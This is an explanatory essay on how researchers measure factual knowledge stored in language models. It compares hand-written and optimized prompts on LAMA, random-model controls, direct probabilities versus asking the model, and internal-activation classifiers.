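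A model is unlikely to swap the labels completely with the templates Sorensen and colleagues used, because people wrote them in ordinary language. A model that has learned how people use the word "positive" will probably use it for positive reviews. The score doesn't measure whether answers keep their usual meanings, which depends on the wording and the model's training. They may be less likely to keep them when a program searches for the wording, although many such programs check the answers directly against labelled facts.

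## Prompts trained to draw out facts, and the controls

A researcher who has labelled facts can use a program to search for the prompt that makes the known answers most probable. Researchers first did this to estimate how many facts a model had stored. Some of them also ran controls to find out how much of a good score came from the prompt itself.

### A test score as a lower bound

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test made of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". The part that later studies used has 34,039 facts, each with a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and a one-token answer (Florence). It covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts and one human-written template for each. By the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it ranks the right answer first among the candidates, which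 here are about 21,000 words.

The best-performing model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, whereas a chatbot only continues a text. Like a chatbot, it gives each possible word a probability, so a one-token answer still has a code length. The smaller version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, got 31.1% of the facts right.

Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording might get more answers out of it. They compared this to a database that stores a fact under "works for" and returns nothing when someone asks for "is working for". The scores are a lower bound only if no template can supply a fact the model lacks. That assumption is plausible for a short sentence written by someone who never looked at the answers, but much less plausible for a prompt that a program has fitted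 to hundreds of them.

### Searching for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected candidate templates by taking phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a known fact, and by paraphrasing templates through translation into German and back. For each relation, they kept the template with the highest accuracy on about 950 training facts, none of which appear in LAMA. Using this template raised BERT's score to 34.1%, and combining several templates for each relation raised it to 39.6%. The collection of templates is called LPAQA.

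Another example from the paper shows that accuracy and code length can disagree. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first, with a log probability of −1.06, and the right answer, Microsoft, had −2.21. With "is created by", Microsoft came first because Intel's log probability fell to −2.30, although Microsoft's also fell slightly, to −2.23.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let the program choose any tokens at all. The prompt for a relation consists of the subject, five "trigger" tokens and the blank, and all facts with that relation share the same triggers. The search repeats these steps:

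1. Pick one trigger and calculate how the log probability of the correct answers would change if the list of numbers that represents the trigger, its embedding, changed slightly.
2. Use this gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement: score of token w = embedding of w · gradient.
3. Run the model on the highest-scoring replacements to get their true effects, and keep the best prompt.

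Frost training, described earlier, estimates token swaps in a similar way. Shin and colleagues used up to 1,000 facts per relation for the search. They barred proper nouns and the training answers from the prompt so that the search couldn't write common answers into it. They reported 42.9% on LAMA and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated. Later evaluators, using LAMA's own vocabulary, got 42.2% with the same prompts.

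Those evaluators were Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Their own method, OptiPrompt, drops the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens. BERT turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts such vectors directly by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. For each relation, it minimises this loss over 800 training facts:

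loss = −(1/N) × sum over the N facts of log P(correct answer | subject, prompt vectors)

The training loss is the average code length of the training answers in nats, so minimising it maximises the bits saved on those answers. Zhong and colleagues, like the others, reported accuracy on the test facts. Their best version starts training from the vectors of the hand-written template.

| Prompt | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All relations |
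|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% |

The hand-written prompts did best on the one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of". Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that a search has trouble finding those that do. These relations also have hardly any facts that share an answer, so a prompt gains almost nothing by favouring a common one. Where a few answers are very common, as with religions or native languages, the trained prompts usually did better than the hand-written ones.

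### What the training facts give away

None of the training facts appear in the test, and you can't work out where John Donne was born from the fact that Dante was born in Florence. To check whether every correct test answer must therefore come from the model, Zhong and colleagues fitted two very simple predictors to the training facts without using BERT.

The first always gives the most common answer in the training facts for that relation. It scored 17.3% on LAMA because one answer dominates some relations. French is the answer for 60% of the native-language facts, and Antarctica for 72% of the continent facts. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers, and it scored 24.6%. For example, it learned that organisations with "football" in their names are usually members of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. On the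 manufacturer relation it scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for always giving the most common answer.

These predictors show that the training facts contain usable patterns. Zhong and colleagues tested whether a prompt can pick up these patterns by training prompts on two damaged versions of BERT. In the random-model control, they reset every weight to a random value, so anything the prompted network gets right must come from the training facts. In the random-embedding control, they reset only the vectors that represent tokens, which keeps the rest of the trained network but removes the connection between tokens and words. They added this control because a completely random network is hard to optimise, and so might understate how well prompts can exploit the data. For comparison, they also trained all the weights of both damaged models on the same facts. The figures below average their results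 over the 41 relations.

| Method | Random model | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 0% | 4.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.6% | 20.3% |
| Training all the weights | 21.0% | 25.8% |

On a smaller test set used to compare several kinds of model, OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random model and 50.8% with the real BERT.

Most of OptiPrompt's successes with the random model came from making it give the most common answer every time. On the continent relation, this scored 72.3%, while the hand-written template scored 25.4% on the real BERT. On the music genre relation, OptiPrompt scored 55.3% on the random model by making it answer "jazz". AutoPrompt got the same score on the real BERT, up from 0.8% with the hand-written template, so that gain isn't necessarily evidence of hidden knowledge.

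AutoPrompt's prompts can have this problem too, even though they scored 0% on the random model. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations, including genre, produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for the position someone held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. The ban on proper nouns and training answers didn't prevent this, because associated words can steer a trained model to an answer. A random network has no such associations, so the control can understate what the prompt supplies.

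Even a small, readable change can have this effect. LPAQA's template for the same relation changes the hand-written "has the position of" to "has the position of a". With that change, BERT answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, while the true share of bishops was 27.3%.

### Facts that are hard to guess

Subtracting the 16.6% from OptiPrompt's 48.6% would not measure BERT's knowledge, because a fact can be both stored and easy to guess, and a prompt may exploit the training facts better in a real model than in a random one. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the test facts into easy ones, which the naive Bayes classifier or either of the fully trained damaged models got right, and hard ones, which all three got wrong.

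| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's gain over the hand-written templates shrinks from 26.7 percentage points on the easy facts to 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt still gains 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is the best evidence in the study that a search can bring out stored facts that ordinary wording misses. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Zhong and colleagues point out that a better predictor might have found patterns behind some of the hard facts too.

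The averages hide opposite effects on individual relations. On the relation between musicians and their instruments, OptiPrompt raised BERT's overall score from 7.6% to 23.6%, but the score on the hard facts, which BERT could only get from what it had stored, fell from 7.5% to 1.4%. On citizenship, the hand-written template "is ___ citizen" scored 0% because BERT filled the blank with words such as "Danish" when the test required the name of a country. LPAQA's "is a citizen of" scored 31.9% on the hard facts. This gain is partly prior repair, because the new wording leads BERT to predict the right kind of word. But the wording names no country, so BERT must already have been able to connect many of these people with the right one.

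Hand-written templates have a milder version of the guessing problem. BERT may guess that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome. On a version of LAMA without such helpful names, Zhong and colleagues report that the hand-written templates score 21.8%, slightly below the 23.8% from always giving the most common answer. A guess from a name at least uses something BERT learned in its original training, though few people would count it as knowing the person's birthplace.

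Shin and colleagues had tried a different control. They gave BERT a sentence that states the fact and asked for the answer, then replaced the answer with a random other one and trained new prompts on the altered data. BERT's accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 56.4%, while a conventional program for extracting facts from text did about equally well on both versions. Evidently BERT had not been getting many of its answers from the sentence. Shin and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge, but the original prompts may also have favoured common answers, which would have helped less once the answers were replaced at random.

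The random-model control also helps compare models. On the smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% with the larger version of BERT and 50.8% with the smaller one. If the larger model were just better at picking up patterns from the training facts, its random version might also score higher, but it scored 19.3%, compared with 19.9% for the smaller model's random version. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger BERT stores 1% or 2% more of the facts.

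### How much a prompt can carry

We can put an upper limit on the information in a prompt by counting the possible prompts. BERT's vocabulary has about 29,000 tokens, so there are 29,000^5 sequences of five tokens, and choosing one takes 5 × log2(29,000), or about 74 bits. Five vectors of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits per number, take 5 × 768 × 16 = 61,440 bits.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report an average entropy of 4.4 per fact for the answers in their training set. They don't give the unit, but the 949 answers would total about 4,200 bits if the figure is in bits, or 6,000 bits if it is in nats. Five vectors therefore have room for all the training answers about ten times over. A model can't use all of this room, since the vectors affect it only through its fixed weights, but the capacity limit doesn't rule out that a vector prompt has memorised its training set.

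The limit on five tokens is much stricter. Suppose the answers were random and the model knew nothing about them. A sender could transmit the choice of prompt in 74 bits and then use the prompted model to encode the answers. On average, the whole message can't be shorter than the entropy of the answers, so even the best prompt can't bring the answers' total code length more than 74 bits below that entropy. Over 800 facts, that is less than 0.1 bits each, so a five-token prompt can't memorise a long list of facts.

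A trained prompt can still save thousands of bits without drawing on stored knowledge, because the same prompt is used for every fact. LAMA has 931 facts about music genres, and the answer to about 55% of them is "jazz". Suppose a network with no stored knowledge spreads its probability evenly over 21,000 words, so that each answer takes 14.4 bits. A prompt that raises the probability of "jazz" to 1/2 saves 13.4 bits on each of about 515 facts and adds 1 bit to each of the others. The total saving is about 6,500 bits, all of it prior repair, although naming one word takes only about 15 bits.

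The size of a saving has to be judged against how much information the prompt could have carried. When one prompt serves many targets, counting the bits in the prompt isn't enough, because scoring hundreds of targets separately credits the same 15 bits of information every time.

Testing on held-out facts can reveal that a prompt has memorised particular training facts, such as Dante's birthplace, but not that it has learned that most of the musicians play jazz, because this is just as useful for the held-out musicians as for the training ones.

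One remedy is to measure savings against a baseline that already accounts for how common each answer is. Another is to change the test. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of this field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), lists a version of LAMA in which all answers are equally common, and a correction by Wang and colleagues that makes all candidate answers equally probable when the prompt contains no subject. Both would remove the reward for saying "jazz". But the correction would leave the links between names and answers that the naive Bayes classifier exploited, and the balanced test might leave some too, so the random-model control would still be needed.

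### Trained prompts for untrained networks

More recent work shows that prompts can improve an untrained network's predictions even more than the LAMA controls suggest. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) used sequences of coin flips because they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly. They measured each network by its extra code length compared with a predictor that is given the coin's bias.

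In one experiment, each sequence of flips came from a new coin with an unknown bias, so a good predictor has to estimate the bias from the flips so far. A small transformer with random weights predicted the flips nearly as well as possible when a trained prompt of six vectors came before the sequence. Beyond 50 flips, the length used to train the prompt, its predictions quickly got worse. Training a prompt in the same way had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older kind of network. A random-model control therefore has to use the same architecture as the model under study and the same kind of prompt.

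The same paper shows that a failed search is weak evidence too. The researchers trained networks on flips of coins of every bias, then looked for prompts to adapt them to a narrower task. For a single coin that lands on one side 20% of the time, a prompt of six trained vectors gave optimal predictions, but none of the 64 possible sequences of six flips did. For an even mixture of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%, no prompt of either kind was optimal. Lengthening the vector prompt to 25 vectors didn't help, but training all the weights worked.

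This happens because a network trained in this way uses the prompt as evidence about the coin's bias. More evidence narrows its estimate towards a single bias, but the mixture requires it to give weight to two separate biases and none to those between them. The network failed because no prompt could put it into that state, not because it lacked knowledge of the coins, since it could predict either one well.

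*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) goes furthest in separating what a network can be made to do from what it has learned. It proves that even language models with random weights can carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of the input and output. The proof starts from 1,857 simple rules, each of which reads two symbols and adds one or two more to the end of a string. Earlier work had shown that systems of this kind can simulate any computer program if the string can grow without limit.

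They then froze an untrained network and trained a codebook, which translates the symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. If the network was above a minimum size, they could find a codebook that made it follow all 1,857 rules correctly. For a trained Llama 4 model, they needed only a fixed written prompt and a hand-made code for the symbols.

The random weights can't have contained any information about the rules, so that information came from training the codebook. Finding an input that makes a model produce some result therefore proves very little about the model, because with a free choice of encoding, such an input exists for any result a computer can produce. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, meaning that people can find a suitable prompt in ordinary language. A working prompt is therefore not enough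 to show that a model has stored a fact. The evidence is much stronger if the prompt is short and works for many facts with different answers, and if the same search fails on an untrained network.

### Why trained prompts look like nonsense

AutoPrompt's prompts are mostly gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain this by what the search leaves out. It minimises the code length of the answer given the prompt, and nothing in that score favours prompts that a person might write. Since unreadable sequences vastly outnumber readable ones, the search usually ends up with one of them. The remedy is to add the prompt's own code length:

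score to minimise = −log2 P(answer | prompt) − log2 P(prompt)

This is the number of bits it takes to describe the prompt and the answer together. Nando Tezoh and colleagues use it to sample prompts, starting from a readable question and repeatedly proposing to replace, insert or delete a few tokens. They tested the method with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 371 questions and compared it with GCG, a search method similar to AutoPrompt. GCG's prompts often made the answer more probable than the original human question did, while the new method's prompts made it slightly less probable but read much more like questions. A language model acting as judge chose the new method's prompts as the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases, though it was instructed to consider how natural the question looked.

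These searches fit a separate prompt to each answer, so there are no held-out facts, and some of the prompts clearly contain the answer. One version of GCG produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", to which the model replied "Federer". Readable prompts can also lead the model to the answer. One asks who "the most professional racing driver" of the current century is, and the model answers Sebastian Vettel. The prompt makes Vettel probable by asking for a famous racing driver, whereas the original question asked who won a particular race.

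Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied unreadable prompts that they had trained to have the same effect as ordinary sentences. They deleted one token at a time from both and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In both, a single token usually had far more influence than the others, and it was often the final punctuation mark. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the trained prompts used rarer tokens than ordinary sentences did and used them more evenly. The vocabulary allows about 15 bits of information per token. An ordinary sentence carries much less because most of its words are predictable, but a trained prompt can come closer to the limit.

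Some researchers also test whether a trained prompt works on other models. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes unreadable prompts for image-recognition models as codes specific to one model, and finds that prompts closer to ordinary language transfer better to other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt's benefit depended on both the model it came from and the model it was used on. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%.

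Transfer is useful to anyone who wants to reuse a prompt, but it doesn't show where the information came from. A prompt that states the answer in plain English supplies all the information itself, and it should work on almost any model. Transfer will fail, even though almost all the information is in the model, when the prompt triggers a passage that only that model has memorised.

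## Probabilities, answers and internal signals compared in one model

When a searched prompt produces a fact, it is hard to tell how much of the fact came from the prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the model and the questions the same and changing only how they read the model. They can measure the probability of the right answer, ask the model for a judgement, or look for a signal in its activations. If one method finds a fact that another misses, the second understated what the model knows, unless the first supplied some of the information itself.

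### Judging sentences

Linguists test language models with pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the shorter code length. Sentence length and rare words affect both sentences about equally, so they mostly cancel out. Alternatively, linguists can show the model the sentences and ask about them.

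Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of 384 simple statements and 222 openings of news articles
- choosing the more plausible last word for 395 sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"
- judging sentences from 735 grammatical–ungrammatical pairs one at a time
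- choosing the better sentence from each of the same 735 pairs.

For the judgements, they measured the probability of replies such as "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2". Both methods therefore use code lengths, one of the sentence itself and the other of a verdict on it.

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best result. Asking the model worked better when it saw both sentences of a pair, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule of grammar, because the model may follow the rule when it predicts text and still fail to answer a question about it.

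Those models are now very old, and later work shows that the result depends on model size. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs. Sentence probabilities were more accurate than the models' answers below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate at or above that size. This fits Hu and Frank's (2024) explanation that answering a question about a sentence is an extra task, which small models do badly.

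The two methods often failed on different sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If each method were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 86.5%.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's verdicts report its own probabilities. If they do, the verdicts should predict that model's sentence probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. For this comparison, they used versions of OLMo-2 that its developers had trained from different random starting points. One version's verdicts predicted another version's probabilities about as well as its own. The test used 294 pairs and could have missed a small effect, but the verdicts seem to be partly separate evidence about what a model has learned.

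### Where asking does better

Asking the model directly has its clearest advantage in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), a study of sentence stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

Pasternak wrote 282 sentence pairs in which the context determines where the stress belongs, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences identified the right one more often than chance in every model, and more often than asking the model did in the smaller ones. But when Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, was asked to choose between the two sentences,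 it was right 95.3% of the time with the better of two prompts, far more often than its sentence probabilities were.

Asking about one sentence at a time generally worked less well. The best form of question may depend on the task, since *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) reports that a yes/no prompt made most models handle references more like people do.

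Pasternak suggests that sentence probabilities are less reliable because models seldom produce stress marks unprompted, whereas a model answering a question only has to read them. To test this, he replaced the usual marks with random ones, as in "$:#book#:$". Sentence probabilities still beat chance in every model, but they generally lost more accuracy than choosing between the sentences did. Choosing was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five.

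Both sentences in a pair contain the marks, so the marks' low probability can't be the whole explanation. But the number of bits the marks add depends on where they appear. For example, stressing "book" might normally add 20 bits and stressing "teacher" 23. If the context calls for stress on "teacher", the 23 might fall to 21. The right sentence would still need more bits than the wrong one, so the model would fail even though the context moved its probabilities in the right direction.

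Subtracting each sentence's extra bits without the context would fix this example. The comparison would then be between how many bits the context saves on each sentence, which is 2 for the right one and none for the wrong one. Pasternak ran every pair without its context to check the dataset for bias, so the same measurements could be used for this correction. It might close part of the gap between the two methods.

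In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) found that asking a model recovered implied meanings more often than direct probabilities did, even in models with no more than 7 billion parameters. Someone who hears that a movie is good, for example, may infer that it isn't excellent. Cho tested three Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, each in 100 sentences, and asking did better in nearly every setting.

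This comparison is weaker evidence because the candidate sentences are not well matched. The direct method compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". The first is longer and would be an odd next sentence, even for a writer who accepts the implication. Asking the model also had an unfair advantage. In the procedure Cho describes, the implied meaning was option 1 when the prompt showed both options, so a model that always favoured "1" would get a perfect score. A perfect score also wouldn't resemble human judgement, since people infer "not hot" from "warm" much less readily than "not all" from "some".

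### Reading a whole rating scale

Researchers can also ask a model for a rating and measure the code length of every possible reply. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) did this with four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models rated how strongly a statement expresses a cause on a scale from 1 to 5.

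The digit with the shortest code length counts as the model's rating. This is also the digit the model is most likely to write, so the method can't give a more accurate rating than asking for that digit directly. The method is useful because it also shows when the model is uncertain between several digits, which then have similar code lengths. The curves were often fairly flat for ambiguous statements such as "Students who study more tend to get better grades", which may or may not describe a cause.

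A steep curve doesn't guarantee a correct rating, though. The smallest model confidently gave a software bug the lowest score for technological characteristics.

Katz also found signs that post-training can distort these ratings. In 30 pairs of figurative and literal passages rated from 1 to 5, the 14-billion-parameter base model rated the figurative passage higher 95% of the time, compared with 67% for its instruction-tuned version. But on a nine-point scale, the rates were 70% and 68%. With so few pairs, the difference may come from the choice of scale as much as from post-training.

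### Several wordings of one answer

Direct probabilities are also hard to use for factual questions, because a correct answer usually has several wordings. Suppose we ask a model where the Empire State Building is, and it gives "New York City" a probability of 0.25, "NYC" 0.20, "New York" 0.15 and "Chicago" 0.30. The correct answers add up to 0.60, but the most probable single answer is wrong. Katz calls this problem surface form competition, citing Holtzman and colleagues (2021).

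Dividing probability among correct wordings also distorts bits saved. "New York City" has a code length of 2 bits, while the three correct wordings together have a code length of 0.74 bits. A prompt that moved the probability of the other two wordings to "New York City" would save 1.26 bits on that target, but this would be prior repair, because the model would be no more likely to be right.

If someone can list the wordings of an answer, the simplest remedy is to add up their probabilities. Otherwise, the usual correction is to score each answer by how many bits the question adds to its log probability, compared with a neutral prompt such as "The answer is". An unusual wording is improbable after either prompt, so the effect of its rarity mostly cancels out. If the question raises the probability of "Chicago" from 0.1 to 0.3, that answer scores 1.6 bits. If it raises "the city of New York"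 from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that answer scores 6.6 bits, so the correct answer ranks first despite its clumsy wording.

The correction can also score absurd answers too highly. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains about 10 bits and would score higher than both of the others. The correction scores each wording separately, so it doesn't recover the total of 0.60. Asking the model to verify a proposed answer is another way to avoid the problem, since the target text is the same verdict however the answer is worded.

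### Ranking answers to factual questions

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared direct probabilities, verification and internal activations on the same facts. They used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

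For each question, the researchers collected the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable next token, plus 1,000 answers drawn at random from its probabilities. They added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions. Another language model then marked all the answers. Exact matching with the reference would have identified only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because most were worded differently.

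Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

If a question has two correct answers and four incorrect ones, there are eight pairs. Ranking at random would get about half of them right. A stricter version counts a question only if every pair is in the right order. The researchers applied the measure to four scores:

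- **Answer probability** is the probability of the complete answer after the question.
- **Length-normalised probability** is the answer probability to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. It ranks answers by average code length per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- **Verification probability** comes from showing the model the question and a proposed answer, and asking whether the answer is correct. It counts only the replies for "correct" and "incorrect".
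- **The internal classifier** estimates whether the answer is correct from the model's activations as it processes the question and answer.

The table gives Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | Verification | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
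| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Adding up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings still gives Volvo only about 0.012 and BMW about 0.762, so wording doesn't explain why the answer probability fails here. Verification does better, raising "Volvo Buses" from almost nothing, but only to a tie for first place with "BMW Group".

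Verification was the best of the three probability scores for every model and relation in the study. The classifier did better than verification in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its K was 40% higher than verification's on average, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

The advantage was much smaller when Gekhman and colleagues used the scores to choose one answer. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave 22.3%, and choosing the one the classifier ranked first gave 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so both methods often picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

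Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the classifier raised its accuracy only from 22.7% to 23.7%. This can happen when a score orders most pairs correctly but still ranks one wrong answer above all the correct ones.

For these facts, the answer probabilities added little to what the ordinary answers had shown. Verification ranked the answers better. It also uses the model's output probabilities, but for a verdict on the answer instead of the answer itself.

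### Whether the classifier adds knowledge

Most surprisingly, the classifier sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the models had never produced it. All the sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. When the researchers added the reference answer to these samples, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all the questions. The figure was 7.2% when the reference answer also had to have a probability below 1%.

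If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability is most likely below 0.3%, a code length of more than 8.4 bits. So in these cases, the model seems to know the fact judging by the classifier, but not judging by the answer's probability.

However, the classifier was itself trained on 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between these facts and the test facts, so the classifier can't have memorised the answers. But like the trained prompts on LAMA, it could have learned to favour common answers, such as record labels with many artists.

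The researchers' choice of training answers may also have helped the classifier. Every correct answer matched the reference answer exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. The classifier may therefore have learned to prefer tidy, standard names. The reference answers added to the test were also names of this kind, so this preference could account for some of the 9%.

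It's unlikely to account for most of it. The spouse questions drew more than 200 different answers each on average, and many of the wrong ones were presumably well-formed names too. Ranking 200 answers at random would put any particular one first 0.5% of the time. The classifier also beat the probability scores on the spouse questions, which have no common answer to favour. It might still have preferred names from the right country or period, though.

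The classifier may have learned a general signal of correctness in the model's activations or a shallow pattern in the answers. Two controls would help to tell which, but the study reports neither. One is to train the same classifier on the activations of an untrained network, as Zhong and colleagues did with prompts. The other is to give the classifier the answer without the question, which would show how well it does from the appearance of the answer alone. The study does report that 1,000 training questions worked nearly as well as 2,000, so what the classifier learned was fairly simple, but that fits either explanation.

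The classifier also had labelled examples that the verification prompt didn't. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as the knowledge an internal score finds beyond what any score based on output probabilities could find, but they tested only three such scores. A verification prompt with a few solved examples, or a classifier trained on several output probabilities, might narrow the gap. The study gives good evidence that these models hold more knowledge than their answer probabilities show, but the 40% gap is specific to the scores compared.

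### Repeated sampling as a test

A simpler test treats a fact as latent if the model gives the right answer at least once in many attempts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, applied it to the codes that medical vocabularies assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They sampled 50 answers for each term from Llama 3.1 8B.

Codes suit this test because each has only one correct form, so its probability isn't divided among wordings. Lucky guesses are also rare because the vocabulary has 18,961 concepts. With 50 attempts per term, a model that picked valid codes at random would find the right one for only about one term in 380.

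The test also predicted how quickly the model learned the codes when the researchers trained it on 800 of these terms. The model learned the codes with signs of latent knowledge after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how common the terms and codes were in medical literature.

But the cutoff of one answer in 50 is crude. A code with a probability of 2% would appear at least once in 64% of such tests, and one with a probability of 0.2% in about 10%. Measuring the code length directly would distinguish the two without sampling. Sampling also finds only facts that the model sometimes produces, so it would miss nearly all of the 9% in *Inside-Out*. The classifier and the sampling test measure different things, although both are called latent knowledge.

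### Facts that return in their original context

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for latent knowledge in much larger models without using probabilities or activations. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their test measures accuracy, so it also works on models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

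In the paper, a fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, typically about 100 words. For example, the text describes the formation of the Scottish band Love and Money and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model has two tasks, completing the sentence and answering a question about the fact. It writes eight responses to each, and more than half of the gradable responses to at least one task must be correct.

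A fact counts as known only if the model passes a harder test, in which it must answer four questions without the original text, again with more than half of its responses to each question correct. Two questions ask for the bassist of Love and Money, and two ask which band Bobby Paterson helped to form.

By these definitions, the frontier models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking tokens they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. But as the models grew, a larger share of their remaining errors concerned facts they did encode.

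Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the original text, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99% of the time, but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. That is a gap of 33 percentage points, even though the original text made no difference. Results for the same fact are surely related, so the real effect is smaller, but it still makes the headline figures hard to interpret.

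Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the same direction as the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. It therefore failed to recall a substantial share, about 17%, even when asked ordinary, direct questions.

Calderon and colleagues argue that the models also store the reverse connection, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four options. But when "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can check the connection in the original direction, from band to bassist. Choosing correctly shows that the model can recognise the pair, which is weaker evidence that it stored the reverse connection.

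### Whether the context allows guessing

The original text might help a model guess a fact it has not stored, because the nationality, period and profession of the people in it can rule out many possible answers. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing answers that seemed hard to guess and by turning off thinking during the encoding test. The smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate also suggests that the text doesn't simply give the answers away.

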